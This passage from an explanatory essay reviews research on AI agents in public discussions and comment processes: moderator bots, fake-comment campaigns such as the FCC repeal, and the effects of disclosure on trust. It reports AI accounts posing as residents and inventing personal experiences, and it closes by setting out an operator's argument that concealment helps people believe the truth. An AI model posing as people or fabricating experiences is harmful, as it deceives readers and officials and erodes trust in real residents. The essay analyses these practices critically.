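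The bot was always called Alex, but the researchers varied the description after its name. The table shows the bot's effects, in standard deviations, compared with groups that had no bot. Asterisks mark results that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Name on the bot's messages | Arguments per person, July | Arguments per person, December | Feeling that the discussion was representative, December |
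|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | +0.16* | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Alex (Moderator) | +0.33* | +0.23* | −0.19* |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | +0.06 | −0.15* |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | +0.15* | −0.19* |

The researchers counted only the arguments that people made, not the bot's, though some people may only have repeated or answered what the bot had suggested. In July, groups raised an average of 14.7 different arguments without the bot and 16.2 with it in either role. In December, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it.

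A well-timed suggestion can start a new line of discussion. In one group, the bot, acting as moderator, pointed out that AI can spot rare symptoms. A participant agreed and said AI could replace a nurse in detecting problems, which led another to ask about nurses losing their jobs. But when the bot took part in a different group simply as "Alex", not as moderator, and said AI might be hard to fit into existing health systems, the others continued without responding.

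Plain "Alex" is the closest of the four to undisclosed AI participation, and it had the least consistent effect. It widened the range of arguments in July but did not change the number of arguments per person in December. Moderators did better, possibly because people pay more attention to a moderator, or because the platform highlighted moderators' messages in orange. An operator who disguises an AI as a resident loses both advantages.

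Despite the wider range of arguments, people in three of the four bot conditions in December found the discussion less representative, a measure that included how well it reflected their own views. In all four, they were less likely to think that everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute, even though the bot had not changed how evenly people took part. In July, only the moderator's effect on representativeness approached statistical significance. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments didn't always fit the conversation, and that a list drawn from experts left out fringe opinions. Residents with an unusual objection to the closure could have the same reaction to an AI that keeps raising the standard points.

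The experiments also used a subject on which many people are open to new ideas. People who are about to lose a parking space may be less open to new arguments.

### Answering people whom others ignore

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents contributed mainly by replying. Over four days, 221 students at a US university discussed Thanksgiving memories and traditions. Three discussion threads contained only people, three included generic AI agents, and three included agents with invented personalities based on the writing styles of real Reddit users. After every two human comments, one of the thread's four agents had a chance to respond. A consent notice told every student that AI agents might take part, but the agents' comments were not labeled as AI.

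In the human-only threads, 63% of the students who posted never received a reply, compared with 27% in the threads with generic agents and 21% in those with agents that had personalities. The students' own comments were also more varied in the threads with agents. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.40 in the human-only threads and 0.30 and 0.31 in the others, on a measure where 1 means identical.

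Students in the human-only threads wrote mostly about common themes such as football, while students in the threads with agents also brought up games, films and other holidays. The agents' replies may have made the comments more varied by drawing out details. About two-thirds of the generic agents' comments contained a question. When one student wrote that the family dog had eaten the Thanksgiving dinner, a generic agent asked whether there was enough left to save the meal, and the student came back to continue the story.

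AI agents can have this effect even when their own comments are much alike. Chakraborty and colleagues also had agents continue 120 Reddit discussions without any people. The average similarity between comments was 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for agents with personalities, compared with 0.23 in the original human discussions. The agents were less toxic than people but covered a much narrower range of ideas. An all-AI discussion would probably be polite and repetitive, even if a few of the same agents could help people say more.

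Only the generic agents come close to being accurate in the sense that matters here. The agents with personalities used first-person language in 94% of their comments, compared with 7% for the generic agents, and often told stories about experiences an AI never had, such as a Thanksgiving dinner. An AI can apparently help a discussion without inventing experiences. The generic agents made the students' comments just as varied as the agents with personalities did, and left only slightly more students without a reply. Students in their threads also felt more heard, rating this 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in both of the other groups.

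The results are less reliable than one might expect from the number of students, because there were only three threads of each kind and one popular story could have influenced a whole thread. Students with AI agents in their threads were also no more likely to post a second time. The AI's own replies accounted for the drop in unanswered comments, since students in the generic threads received fewer replies from each other (0.35 per person, compared with 0.48 in the human-only threads). A resident who asks how delivery vans will reach the shops can get a correct answer from anyone, including an AI, but someone who writes about losing sleep may want a neighbour to have read the comment, and an AI's reply would only give the false impression that one had.

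*Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024) reports similarly mixed results from debate games. AI agents kept to the topic better than people and made everyone more productive, but people found them less convincing and less confident than other humans.

Adding AI text doesn't always improve a discussion. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave 680 Americans, in groups of five, different kinds of AI help with their own comments. Every kind made comments longer, with a chat assistant raising the average from 19 words to 29. But people in groups with the chat assistant or AI conversation starters rated each other's comments as less informative and lower in quality, and every kind of help led to more dislikes. The bots that improved discussions supplied something specific that was missing,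 whereas these tools often lengthened comments people would have written anyway.

### Helping a group use what it already knows

An AI can improve a group's decision even when it has no facts to contribute. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw some facts that the whole group had and some that nobody else had. Each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so groups could find the best one only by sharing what they knew.

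In groups choosing between candidates, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It did not know the facts about the candidates or which one was best. With the facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (57%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without it. The 57% result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of their private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it.

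In an earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts than groups without one and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, but according to Córdova and colleagues, this did not reliably lead to better decisions. Their own facilitator may have done better because it also tried to stop groups from agreeing too early, though they didn't test its three techniques separately.

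A street consultation has no single right answer of this kind, but residents know different things about the street. One knows when the delivery vans come, and another knows where wheelchair users cross. An AI that asked each of them could bring more facts into the discussion without adding any of its own.

### Whether the gains needed concealment

The facilitator in the hiring experiment never posed as a member of the group, so its large effect didn't depend on concealment. Two other experiments compared labelled and unlabelled AI. In the December experiment by Vuk and colleagues, the moderator's effect on the number of arguments was about a third smaller with an AI label, and the participant's was slightly larger, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out that a label has some drawback, but it provides no evidence that hiding the AI helped.

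*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports a similar result for creative ideas. Without AI examples, people's ideas became more alike during the experiment. Seeing many AI examples counteracted this about equally whether people knew an AI had produced them (an effect of 0.57) or not (0.53).

Neither Proma and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues tested a labelled version, so their results can't settle the question. Their participants also knew that an AI might be present, unlike the residents on the street. A label might weaken corrections on some subjects, as Ballot and colleagues' results on COVID-19 conspiracy theories suggest. The feeling of being heard seems more likely to depend on concealment, because a student who learns that only an AI replied may no longer feel heard.

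The operator of the street accounts could therefore have offered most of these benefits openly, without inventing neighbours. One labelled account could have posted the collision figures from the next town, listed the arguments nobody had raised and asked follow-up questions of residents who had received no reply.

### More accounts, or an operator with a stake

One account is enough to supply a missing fact. If thirty-nine more accounts repeat it, readers may be more likely to notice it, but the repetition adds no information. The bot in the health care discussions posted at most three times in ten minutes.

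But a large share of AI comments doesn't necessarily spoil a discussion. Agents wrote about a third of the comments in the Thanksgiving threads that included them, not far below the 40% on the street page, and the students' comments still became more varied. However, these agents weren't trying to win an argument, and nobody was counting comments for and against. The share mattered more in Chen and colleagues' naming game, where agreement fell when agents made up a third or a half of the group.

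Greater agreement also doesn't necessarily mean that a discussion has improved. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease through a network with 25 positions. At each position, a person or an AI read the neighbouring statements, picked the one the group would most likely accept and rewrote it. People didn't know which neighbours were AI. After eight rounds, opinions were less polarised in the half-AI network than in the all-human network (0.20 against 0.45, measured by how widely opinions varied). But statements that red meat is not to blame had disappeared from the half-AI network.

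This could be chance, since the researchers ran each of these two networks only once. The instructions also encouraged everyone to look for agreement. Still, if the same thing happened on the street, a measure of polarisation would improve even though thirty residents' views had disappeared from the discussion.

None of these experiments involved an operator who stood to gain from a particular outcome. The researchers took the correct answers from official statistics and fact-checkers, or had the bot choose at random among arguments from both sides. An operator who did stand to gain could imitate the helpful behaviour, post nothing false, and still leave people worse informed.

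Suppose residents hold four false beliefs about the closure. Two make it look better than it is and two make it look worse, and each shifts the odds that it is a good idea by a factor of 1.5. The errors cancel out, so a resident who should be undecided is undecided. The operator then corrects only the two beliefs that make the closure look worse. The resident now has half as many false beliefs, but the remaining two raise the odds to 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, so the resident is 69% confident that the closure is a good idea instead of 50%. The belief-by-belief scoring that Proma and colleagues used would still count this as a move towards the truth.

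Counting arguments has the same weakness. Suppose there are five good arguments on each side and residents have raised three of each. A neutral bot that adds two of the missing arguments at random favours neither side on average. An operator's bot that adds the two missing arguments for the closure leaves five arguments for it and three against. Both bots bring the total to eight, so by this measure they widen the range of arguments equally.

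A facilitator with a stake in the closure could influence the discussion without mentioning the closure's merits, by encouraging only the quiet residents who seemed likely to support the plan. Every message it sent could be accurate and polite, and all the facts in the discussion would come from real people.

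## When comments are counted as evidence of what the public wants

A council that reads a comment under a resident's name gets a fact or argument, and also infers that a member of the public holds this view and cares enough to write. If an operator posts an AI's comment under an invented name, that inference is false, however accurate the comment is. This matters most to an official who has to report what residents want.

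### What an official infers from 70 to 30

Suppose a planning officer treats the 100 comments about the street as a random sample of local opinion. The officer would estimate support at 70%, give or take 9 points. If residents were evenly split, a random sample of 100 would contain 70 or more supporters about once in 25,000 tries, so the officer would feel safe reporting a clear majority. The 60 real comments alone give an estimate of 50%, give or take 13 points, which doesn't support that conclusion.

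Experienced officials know that commenters aren't a random sample, because people with strong feelings write and most others don't. But they can still use the number of comments in favour as a minimum for support. If 200 adults live on the street and only they can comment, seventy comments in favour seem to show that at least 35% of them want the closure. Invented residents inflate this minimum, which self-selection can't do. Only thirty of the seventy commenters are real, so the true minimum is 15%.

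Even after discovering the fraud, the officer can't correct the count without knowing which comments are fake. Suppose the officer learns only that forty of the hundred comments are fake. If all forty were on the supporters' side, the real residents are split 30 to 30. If thirty were on the opponents' side and ten on the supporters', the residents are 60 to 0 in support. Support among the residents who commented could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

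### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million, and the New York Attorney General's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

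Most of the people whose names appeared on the industry's side had not agreed to be named. Broadband companies funded a $4.2 million campaign for repeal, which hired marketing firms to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. According to the investigators' report, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), nearly all of these firms "simply fabricated" the responses instead. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that about 8.5 million comments used the names and personal details of real people without their knowledge or consent. One supposed supporter, Kenneth Langsam, had died seven years earlier. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that a college student in California submitted about 7.7 million comments for the other side, using made-up identities.

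These two sets of fakes nearly cancelled each other out, but they far outnumbered the roughly four million other comments. The investigators wrote that many of the industry's comments gave the FCC "cover" for the repeal. That suggests officials could use the numbers to justify a decision, but it doesn't show that the numbers changed the decision.

This fraud didn't require a language model, and it was easier to spot without one. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. An AI that words every comment differently would remove that repetition.

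### Letters from voters who did not exist

The broadband campaign also sent Congress 500,000 fabricated letters, according to Free Press' *New York Attorney General Finds the Broadband Industry Funded Illegal Scheme* (2021). Politicians have long treated mail as a sign of what voters care about, partly because a letter takes effort to write. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could produce letters that legislators would mistake for human-written ones.

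In the experiment described in the Brookings article, researchers had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, such as gun control and taxes. They then trained GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to write similar ones. They sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by the AI. Legislators answered the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. The response rates were almost identical on guns and health care, and about 4 points apart on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

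The senders were invented in both groups, so no voter had agreed to any of these letters. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of false letter, and students deceived legislators about as well as GPT-3 did. The difference is that AI lowers the cost of sending thousands. A reply also doesn't show that anybody added the letter to a tally or reconsidered a vote, since an office may answer every letter that looks genuine. Some of the AI's letters didn't look genuine, and one legislator became suspicious of a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, a slip that current models would seldom make.

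### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

A case in Southern California provides more direct evidence that officials respond to volume. In June 2025 the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for campaigns. An agenda item normally attracts fewer than ten comments. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation reprinted in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

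Matt Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, also said that it had helped change the outcome, though he said so in a sponsored article promoting the method. The board had other reasons to hesitate, since a federal prosecutor had threatened legal action and, by Klink's count, almost forty local governments opposed the rules.

It is unclear how many of the people named on the comments had agreed to send them. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that agency staff contacted 172 of them and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent their comments, and three said they knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, their replies would be consistent with anything from about 15% to 95% of the comments being unauthorised. It is also uncertain whether the campaign used AI, because CiviClick's chief executive denies that it did.

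Takemura describes two similar cases. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents had never sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a campaign used another platform that advertises AI to send emails opposing air quality rules, and ten people said they had not sent the emails attributed to them.

In October 2026, New Mexico's Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, examined a larger set of comments, the 17,419 submitted on an air quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments* (Bowling, 2026) reports that about 60% were copies of one supportive form letter, sent from some 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700 or so, mostly against the permit, came from just 17 addresses. One computer was used to submit 22 comments in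 the names of officials, local governments and organisations, and several of those officials told Torrez that they had not agreed to this. Residents of three cities had earlier complained that, after canvassers approached them, their names appeared on supportive comments without their permission.

Other people in the New Mexico count may well have agreed. A genuine letter-writing campaign can produce thousands of identical letters from thousands of addresses, and an opposition group could have uploaded comments collected from real supporters. Torrez did not say who was responsible for any particular comment, and he did not find that AI had written the comments. But he concluded that a number of them "cannot be read as a measure of public opinion" until the state verifies them.

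So far, these American cases are better evidence about stolen names than about AI. They also show that it is hard to check afterwards whether people consented, even for an agency that has their names.

### Real residents with AI-written words

If thirty residents each ask a chatbot to write their comment and then sign it, a count of thirty residents is correct. But officials also read comments to judge how strongly people feel and how much thought they have given the matter, and an AI's wording can change both impressions.

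Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 UK adults each respond to three political proposals. For every proposal, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own.

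Another 10,017 people, who didn't know AI was involved, then rated the paragraphs and their writers. The researchers left out AI paragraphs that the writer liked less than their own, since people would be unlikely to use those. The table shows how the AI's help changed some of the ratings.

| What readers rated | Change with AI help, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
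| How hopeful the writer seemed | +9.1 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How open the writer seemed to other views | −0.8 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |

Readers also took the AI-assisted writers to be better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers.

These changes are distortions only if people's own paragraphs gave a truer impression, which they might not have, because some people struggle to express what they think. Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with what the writers had reported about themselves and found that AI help had made the impressions less accurate, even though about half of the writers who preferred the AI's version said it was because it reflected their opinion better.

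The AI also narrowed the differences in how confident people seemed. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually hesitant gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. On the consultation page, a resident who mildly favours the closure would therefore look more like one who has campaigned for it for years. An official who wanted to give the campaigner's view more weight would find it harder to tell the two apart.

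Most writers did not want an AI to make their politics look more extreme, but warning a new group of writers that it tends to do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred its text. The researchers also tried generating several drafts and picking the one that a trained model predicted would distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%.

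In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points more than the same writers' own paragraphs. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and undetectable where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues conclude that this distortion causes the extra persuasion. But the AI tended to change most where the writer's own paragraph was weakest, so those paragraphs may have been easier to improve on.

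Some people let an AI decide what their opinion is as well as how to word it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes and can later join debates without asking. Users sign up for this and can edit or withdraw anything the agent writes. But opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (average similarity 0.745, compared with 0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words.

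Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is rough. Low and colleagues think the model's own leanings may be filling in where it lacks information about the user. A council that received such comments could count the people behind them, all of whom had agreed to let an AI speak for them, but it wouldn't know whether any of them had thought about the street.

### Meaning it and living with it

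Many philosophers would object to the forty comments even if no official counted them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, associates Jürgen Habermas and others with a tradition in which a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the reasoning that leads to it. For the decision to be legitimate, participants have to speak on roughly equal terms, be willing to change their minds and aim at the common good instead of their own advantage.

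Habermas also requires sincerity. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argues that anyone trying to reach an understanding with others implicitly claims that their statement is true, that it is right to make it in that setting, and that they mean it. Listeners can challenge the first claim with evidence and the second with argument, but they can judge the third only by whether the speaker later acts accordingly. An accurate comment signed "Ruth Marsh" satisfies the first claim but not the third, because no Ruth Marsh exists to mean it or act on it. Habermas would call the operator's method concealed strategic action, in which someone pursues a result while appearing to seek agreement.

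People can sincerely endorse words they didn't write. Someone who signs a petition can mean every line of it, and so can a resident who signs a chatbot's paragraph. The results on editing suggest that some people sign chatbot text rather easily, but the same is true of petitions.

Another argument concerns who has standing to take part. The political theorist Lowry Pressly, in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, asks what people might lose, and gain, when machines become their partners in democratic deliberation. One possible loss is a partner who has to live with the outcome. A resident who argues for the closure will have to wait for the slower bus, and may meet the neighbour whose deliveries have become harder. Each can ask the other for reasons because the council's decision will bind them both. The AI writing as Ruth Marsh will never wait for the bus or meet a neighbour. The problem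 would remain even if the assurance view of testimony were wrong and readers had every reason to believe her figures.

But councils also take evidence from people with nothing at stake, such as a traffic engineer in another city. Having to live with the result seems to matter for having a say in the decision, but much less for supplying facts. If the operator lives on the street, they have the same standing as any other resident and are entitled to one comment. The argument from standing is therefore a reason not to count the other thirty-nine names, but it gives no reason to discard the facts in the comments under those names.

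Residents who argue with the accounts lose out too, because they are trying to win over a neighbour who doesn't exist. An opponent of the closure who spends an evening debating a hidden AI may still get some useful practice. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that people exercise and develop civic abilities when they deliberate, so an assembly's value isn't limited to its recommendations.

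### Weighing reasons instead of counting heads

Officials could avoid much of this by ignoring the totals and judging only the reasons. US agencies are supposed to work roughly this way when they make rules. They invite "data, views, or arguments", and courts expect them to respond to significant points. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the content of comments matters. It used language models to match 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 with changes in the final rules. Of the comments matched to a revised provision, 11% had their wording taken directly into the rule, as did 26% of those matched to a newly added provision. Some agencies may have been planning those changes anyway, so a match doesn't prove that the comment caused the change.

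If the council judged the street comments only by their reasons, the false names would do much less damage. But the strength of some reasons depends on how many people they affect. To weigh lost sleep against longer bus journeys, the council needs to know roughly how many residents have each problem. The extra comments also take time to read. An official with ten hours for reading can give each of 100 comments six minutes, but could have given each of the sixty real ones ten minutes.

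AI comments may also be a poor source of reasons. When Spangher and colleagues asked models for feedback on proposed rules, only 18–30% of it matched points that people had raised. Some of the rest could have been useful because it was new, but the models' feedback tended to be more general than people's comments, which included specifics, citations and personal experience. Most models' feedback also agreed most with government commenters and least with labour unions.

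*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a compromise in which agencies count duplicate letters as a sign of how much the public cares, but not as independent technical evidence. Agencies would also flag near-identical AI comments from a single source. This approach suits a form letter that thousands of people have chosen to send. But the flagging wouldn't catch forty comments that an AI has worded differently, and the number of duplicates means little unless the people named on the letters agreed to send them.

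The best argument for allowing AI-written comments is that some people can't easily write their own. Weinberg lists disability, care duties, distance and language among the barriers to public discussion, and thinks AI could help with them, though the early evidence is mixed. Röttger and colleagues' results give this some support. The people whose own writing made the weakest impression gained the most from AI help, which also made writers seem more fluent in English. A resident with a good point about wheelchair access may gladly accept sounding a little too confident if the comment would otherwise go unread.

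Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email in 2026 after a rise in AI-written submissions, some of them inaccurate or irrelevant, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals, and each appeal costs €50, so the senders were presumably people with genuine grievances. One official complained that the appeals could be so long that staff risked missing the point. Another worried that requiring a web form would make the process less accessible.

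Instead of inventing commenters, the street operator could have offered the same AI to residents who lacked the time or confidence to write, and let each of them decide whether to sign the result. That might have produced fewer than forty comments in favour, and some against.

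## What concealment and disclosure do to trust

A resident who writes a comment unaided can still be distrusted when other accounts on the page are hidden AIs. Readers who know that such accounts are common but can't tell which ones they are have reason to doubt everyone. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool for people who support each other on mental health forums, calls this "authorship spillover". Participants expected that people who knew about the tool would start to doubt whether a person had written any given reply. Better AI writing wouldn't help, because the doubt comes from not knowing who wrote what. These were participants' predictions, and the study did not observe a forum that had lost its members' trust.

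### How much a stranger's word is worth

Suppose again that a resident who judges whether the closure would reduce collisions is right 60% of the time, so that one comment saying it would multiplies the odds by 1.5. Now suppose that a share h of the accounts are hidden AIs, and that as far as readers know, their operators would take the same side whatever the truth. If the operators are as likely to be on one side as the other, the comment should multiply the odds by only

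(0.6(1 − h) + 0.5h) / (0.4(1 − h) + 0.5h)

If all the hidden accounts favour the closure, 0.5h becomes h in both places. The table shows what a reader who starts at even odds should believe after ten such comments.

| Share of accounts that are hidden AIs | Odds if they are equally likely to take either side | Odds if they all favour the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 10% | 38 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
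| 40% | 11 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.2 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |

In the last column, a comment against the closure keeps its full weight because only a resident would have written it, but real residents who agree with the operator lose credibility.

The discount does most harm to personal reports. Readers can't be sure that a person wrote "I can't sleep with the window open", because a hidden AI may invent experiences, as many of the Zurich accounts did. They could be sure if they knew that every hidden AI was accurate, since an accurate AI would never make that claim. A resident who can't sleep also has no evidence to show a doubtful reader, whereas one who quotes the council's traffic count can point to the count.

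### What people suspect

People already suspect AI where there is none. After Chakraborty and colleagues' Thanksgiving discussions, 61% of the students who answered a questionnaire about a human-only thread thought that someone in it was an AI. The figures were 66% and 64% for the two sets of threads that did include AI, so the students' suspicions were almost useless for detecting it.

But the 61% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a student could think that an AI was probably present and still trust nearly everyone who posted. Each thread had about 25 students, and a student who gave each of the other 24 a 4% chance of being an AI would put the chance of at least one at 62%.

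Suspicion was a better sign of a bot in the election experiment by Proma and colleagues, where 22% of people in human-only networks reported interacting with a bot, compared with 51% in networks with a bot. If the chance of a bot was 50% beforehand, one such report would raise it to 70%, but only to 52% in the Thanksgiving threads. The researchers in both studies had warned people that an AI might be present, which probably made them more suspicious. Proma and colleagues conclude that recognising the bot didn't undermine its influence, but an average for the whole group can't show whether the people who spotted it were influenced less than the rest.

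Møller and colleagues asked about suspicion of individual participants. In discussion groups without AI tools, members suspected a participant of using AI in 13.8% of cases, compared with 38% to 44% in groups with tools. Much of the suspicion in the groups with tools was justified, since 64% to 94% of participants there used their tool at least once. Most of the suspicion in the groups without tools was presumably mistaken.

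Readers who try to pick out AI comments one by one do little better than chance. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants told AI-written self-descriptions from human ones with 50–52% accuracy. Suppose someone reading the street page is right 52% of the time about both kinds of comment and skips every comment that seems artificial. This reader skips 21 of the forty AI comments, but also 29 of the sixty that residents wrote. The AI's share of the comments left to read falls only from 40% to 38%.

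Dibia also cites a study in which people who write with language models every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Other readers rely on misleading cues, such as wordiness and grammatical errors, according to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024). False suspicion may therefore fall more heavily on some residents, perhaps including those who write in a second language.

Dibia searched 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers for suspicions of AI authorship that no researcher had prompted. About 4% of the reviews suggested that an AI had written the book. The share was below 6% in every category except books about generative AI, where it was 35% (13 of only 37 reviews). Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others seemed to use "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow writing. A resident who writes a dull but honest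 comment could attract the same complaint.

Mixing AI and human writing may reduce trust further. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on the profiles of Airbnb hosts. Readers trusted the profiles about equally when all carried an AI label and when all were human. When readers saw a mixture, they trusted the AI-labelled profiles less. The street page is also a mixture, but nothing marks the AI comments, so readers can't limit their distrust to those comments.

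There is less evidence about how discovering a deception affects trust. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent with a hidden incentive and learned of the incentive either during the conversation or afterwards. Both groups trusted AI in general less after the study than before it. But they knew all along that the agent was an AI, so the result is not evidence about trust in strangers who might be AIs.

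The members of r/changemyview found out that they had been arguing with hidden AIs. Retraction Watch reports that some of the roughly 1,500 comments on the moderators' announcement were about trust. It quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked whether people would trust that they weren't engaging with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. These reactions don't measure whether trust changed. A better test would be whether members awarded fewer deltas to human strangers after the announcement than before it.

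### A harm or a sensible correction

A reader who trusts each comment less in proportion to the share of accounts that are undisclosed AIs is reasoning well. If 40% of the accounts were undisclosed AIs, the reader's earlier trust was a mistake, and finding out corrects it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how to credit AI-generated images on social media, likewise suggests that lower trust after disclosure may be appropriate rather than a failure of the disclosure.

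The real residents are still worse off than if nobody had hidden an AI, because cautious readers now doubt them too. Shopkeepers who refuse large banknotes because some are forged may be acting sensibly, but customers with genuine notes can't spend them. The residents were wronged by whoever hid the AI, not by the cautious readers.

Undisclosed AI participation leads readers to trust strangers more than they should while it goes undetected, and makes them trust real people less once it is discovered. Accuracy reduces the first harm, because misplaced trust does less damage when the statement is true, but it doesn't reduce the second. A human campaigner posting under forty invented names would do the same damage.

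A single hidden account beside sixty residents would justify almost no discount, since it would reduce the factor of 1.5 to about 1.49. But readers rarely know the true share of hidden accounts and have to guess it from news reports and odd-sounding comments. One exposed operator could make them suspicious of pages where no AI has ever posted, and discounting comments there isn't a sensible correction. Suspicion may do some good if it encourages people to cite evidence that anyone can check.

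### The penalty for admitting AI use

Disclosing the AI, the obvious remedy for these harms of concealment, also reduces trust. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults about discussions in which either a human or an AI would do some of the organising, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three done by humans and three by AI, chosen at random from a list of twelve. People were less willing to take part when an AI would do the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse.

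The penalty was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI for society or tended to attribute human qualities to machines, and larger among those who worried about AI's risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who stay away from deliberation because of it. In the street closure example, a council that openly used an AI facilitator might hear less from residents who distrust AI, whatever they think of the closure.

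The survey measured only expectations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people how interested they would be in joining such a session and whether they agreed with statements such as "I trust this process", but nobody took part in one. In the hiring experiment, people who worked with a disclosed AI facilitator made better decisions. The survey also covered only AI that helps run a discussion, and AI that argues in one might put people off more.

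*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI in their own work were also trusted less, apparently because using AI seemed less legitimate. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and the effect was smaller but still present among people who liked technology. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that saying the AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had checked it, didn't help. Trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use.

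Other results are more mixed. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes studies in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned their source. Altay and Gilardi, whom Röttger and colleagues cite, found that people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated "even if true or human-made", because they assumed that AI had done all the work. But *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a larger experiment by Li and Yang in which an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible content seemed. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod and Cools varied how much detail a news article gave about its use of AI. They found that not every disclosure lowered trust, though they had only 40 participants.

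When disclosing AI help lowers readers' trust, honest people have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a resident loses 10 points of readers' trust by admitting that a chatbot helped with a comment, and 20 points if somebody else reveals it. The resident then loses less trust on average by keeping quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Since readers can barely recognise AI writing, the chance is probably much lower than that. The residents who label their comments will tend to be the most scrupulous, and readers will trust them less while fully trusting those who used AI and said nothing. As more people notice this and stop labelling, the share of comments with hidden AI writing grows, which gives readers more reason to doubt everyone.

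### Hiding the AI so that people will believe the truth

The penalty also gives operators an argument for concealment. The fire brigade has approved the street plan, and some residents would skip a comment saying so if it carried an AI label. Hiding the AI would leave those residents better informed, so the operator might claim that concealment helps them. Ballot and colleagues' results on COVID-19 conspiracy theories give this claim some support.

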